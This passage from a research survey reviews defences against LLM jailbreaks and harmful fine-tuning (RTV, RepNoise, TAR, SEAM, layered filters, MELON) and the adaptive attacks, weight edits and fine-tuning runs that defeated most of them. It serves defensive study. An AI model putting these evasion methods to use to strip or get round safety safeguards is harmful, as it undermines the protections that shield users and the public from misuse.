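Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers *f*(*x*) for a prompt *x*. It compares these with the average μ and covariance Σ of ordinary harmless prompts, and separately with those of plain harmful requests, using the distance

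$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If a prompt is far from both groups, RTV flags it as a jailbreak.

RTV caught all 164 attack prompts made to evade JBShield, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of prompts that contain no jailbreak. Derya and Sunar also designed attacks on RTV itself. The best succeeded on 7% of 100 requests (95% interval about 3% to 14%) and took about 13 times as many search steps.

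RTV was worse than JBShield at catching some standard jailbreaks. It detected 58% of prompts from the PAIR attack and 72% from AutoDAN, while JBShield detected 77% and 97%, respectively. JBShield had the advantage of seeing examples of each attack in advance.

Nobody else appears to have tested RTV yet. Its designers tried it on one model and promised to release the code after peer review. The 7% figure is the same kind of evidence as JBShield's original 0%, since in both cases the defence's designers also designed the attack on it. Derya and Sunar describe their test in much more detail, though, so an outsider would have a better starting point.

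### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone with a model's weights can quickly remove ordinary safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) proposed RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The paper reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. The paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

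Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the weights that both teams had released. The original RepNoise test used the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, but at two of the three learning rates the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise.

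TAR gave a similar result. The version they tested was supposed to have lost dangerous biological knowledge, and before the attack it answered about 25% of multiple-choice questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. For three attack set-ups from the original paper, the best of five runs raised this to more than 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. Taking the best of five runs is fair because an attacker can also train several copies and keep the one that works.

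Small changes to the set-up also changed the results. The attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training library than with the designers' own code. Changing only the learning-rate schedule made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had worked largely by making the first few training steps unstable, which an attacker can avoid. The original scoring also missed knowledge that the first released version of TAR still had. Putting each question in the model's normal chat format and reading its full answer raised the score from 25% to over 45% without fine-tuning.

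Averaging also made TAR look stronger. Its designers reported the mean result over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same method on the same data with different settings. In the same paper, they reported that LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, largely broke the defence.

Both teams acknowledged problems with their defences. The RepNoise paper describes its method as very sensitive to settings. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes over the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another. The TAR team found that its training data had been contaminated with material the model was supposed to forget. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, using the chat format no longer revealed that knowledge. They traced part of the seed problem to a software library that overrode their chosen seeds.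 In their updated tests, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied by step 1,000, a much narrower claim than 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found that the new version had also become too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

### Later tests of durability

Newer safeguards have had similar trouble. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training. They applied each defence to four public models and fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

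An attack can easily make a model "more harmful than at release", and the results were uneven. The VAA defence kept harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr 7B, throughout training. In some other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is what some of the defences aim for. But on Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness scores of all six defended models ended up within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

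*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 public models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences, including TAR and circuit breakers. The team used the weights released by the defences' designers, so a failure could not be due to a badly rebuilt defence. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering a general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates the result slightly, but is unlikely to explain such high scores for every model.

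An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own models with TAR and with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They then used a known method that edits the weights to suppress refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate against SEAM rose from 2% to 73%. TAR did better, with a rate of 26%, while a model with neither defence had a rate of 85%.

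TAR's remaining protection is hard to measure because one table in the paper gives a 33% success rate and another gives 77% for what seems to be the same attack on HarmBench. All these rates count a request as broken if any of 96 attack variants worked. With a single variant chosen at random, the success rate on the first set of requests was 4% to 5% against both defences. When one variant was chosen in advance using separate test data, the rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

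Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model something new. The undated forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project that took this approach, the biggest advance so far in resisting tampering.

### Whether a broken defence still raises the attacker's cost

Defences against fine-tuning add little to an attacker's costs. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This weakens the argument that a defence is useful if it makes attacks more expensive, even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. A defence that survives 500 steps might still prevent a developer from removing the safeguards by accident.

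The reply is stronger for hosted systems, where a provider can limit attempts or close accounts. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would typically need about 173 tries instead of 6. However, this result covers a single pair of tasks, and on one version of GPT-5 the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

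Another reply is that the tests assume unrealistic access or too many attempts. This is a fair objection to the first circuit breaker re-test if the model is hosted. It is a much weaker objection to the human testing, because the testers saw only the agent's behaviour and its reasoning, and the best of them needed as few as 50 queries on some scenarios. The automated search used information that real attackers may lack, such as the filters' confidence scores. Its researchers openly assumed a well-funded attacker and argued that a defence is not secure if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. A company worried mainly about casual misuse could reasonably set a lower standard, if it says so.

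### Combined defences

Many developers use several defences together, so testing each one alone may understate their protection. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran the first systematic study of combinations, using 19 attacks and 15 defences that covered input filters, changes to the prompt and output filters. Their most secure combination used two input filters, a safety reminder in the prompt and three output filters. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on average, so an attack that had worked 80% of the time would work about 2% of the time. It also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2%.

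The combinations also worked on two newer models that were not used to choose them. On GPT-5.4 mini, the most secure combination stopped every attack but also blocked 7.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The layers did overlap. If two filters stop shares *a* and *b* of attacks and their misses are unrelated, together they should stop

$$1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

Used alone on outputs, the filters Llama Guard and WildGuard reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% respectively. If they missed attacks independently, using both would reduce success by about 90%, but the measured reduction was 83.7%. The filters therefore seem to miss many of the same attacks, though the 90% estimate is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models.

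A more serious limitation is that Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and none was designed to beat these filters. The original tests of the twelve defences had the same weakness. Luo and Han acknowledge this limitation and explain that choosing attacks to suit particular defences would have introduced a different bias. Their study therefore supports layering filters only against known, single-message jailbreaks. PromptGuard, which is part of all three combinations they recommend, cut the success of known jailbreaks by 54% on its own, but adaptive prompt injections succeeded 94% of the time against a Gemini agent that used it.

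*The Attacker Moves Second* includes a small adaptive test of layered defences, which pairs each filter once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Meta SecAlign, the same model after defensive training. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the median number of queries that successful attacks needed.

| Filter | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 queries | 96%, 37 queries |
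| PIGuard | 61%, 45 queries | 64%, 93 queries |
| Model Armor | 82%, 22 queries | 82%, 70 queries |
| MELON | 95%, 13 queries | 84%, 77 queries |

Adding the trained defence to PIGuard or Model Armor did not lower the attack success rate, but successful attacks took two to three times as many queries. With MELON, they took about six times as many. Layered defences therefore slowed this attacker much more than they stopped it, and 70 to 93 queries is still a small number for an automated attack.

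The circuit breakers paper also suggested adding another layer of defence, a detector that reads the model's activations. The paper noted that the detector had been tested only against attackers who did not know about it.

### Open and hosted defences

Meta SecAlign and Model Armor both did badly under adaptive attack, but outsiders can learn more from the Meta SecAlign result because the model's weights are public. Anyone can repeat the test on the same weights and compare the model with the Llama model it came from. The attack search needed only the model's outputs, so open weights matter less for breaking the defence than for checking the result and finding out why the defence failed.

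Model Armor is proprietary, so a later team that measured a different success rate could not tell whether its attack was better or Google had changed the filter. The original test was also less independent than most, since several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind.

Hosted systems can also look safer than their individual defences are. In trial runs by Luo and Han, attacks on the most advanced hosted models almost never succeeded, which left too little for an added defence to improve. They also warn that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules, as a security tester's account does. Two teams could therefore send the same requests to the same hosted model in the same week and face different defences.

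A provider that hosts its model can watch for repeated attempts, block users and fix a weakness once someone reports it. The developer of a public model can do none of this after release, and anyone running their own copy can leave out the filters. Public models therefore need tougher testing before release, but few developers report any. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to be the only leading public model whose developer reported testing against malicious fine-tuning before release.
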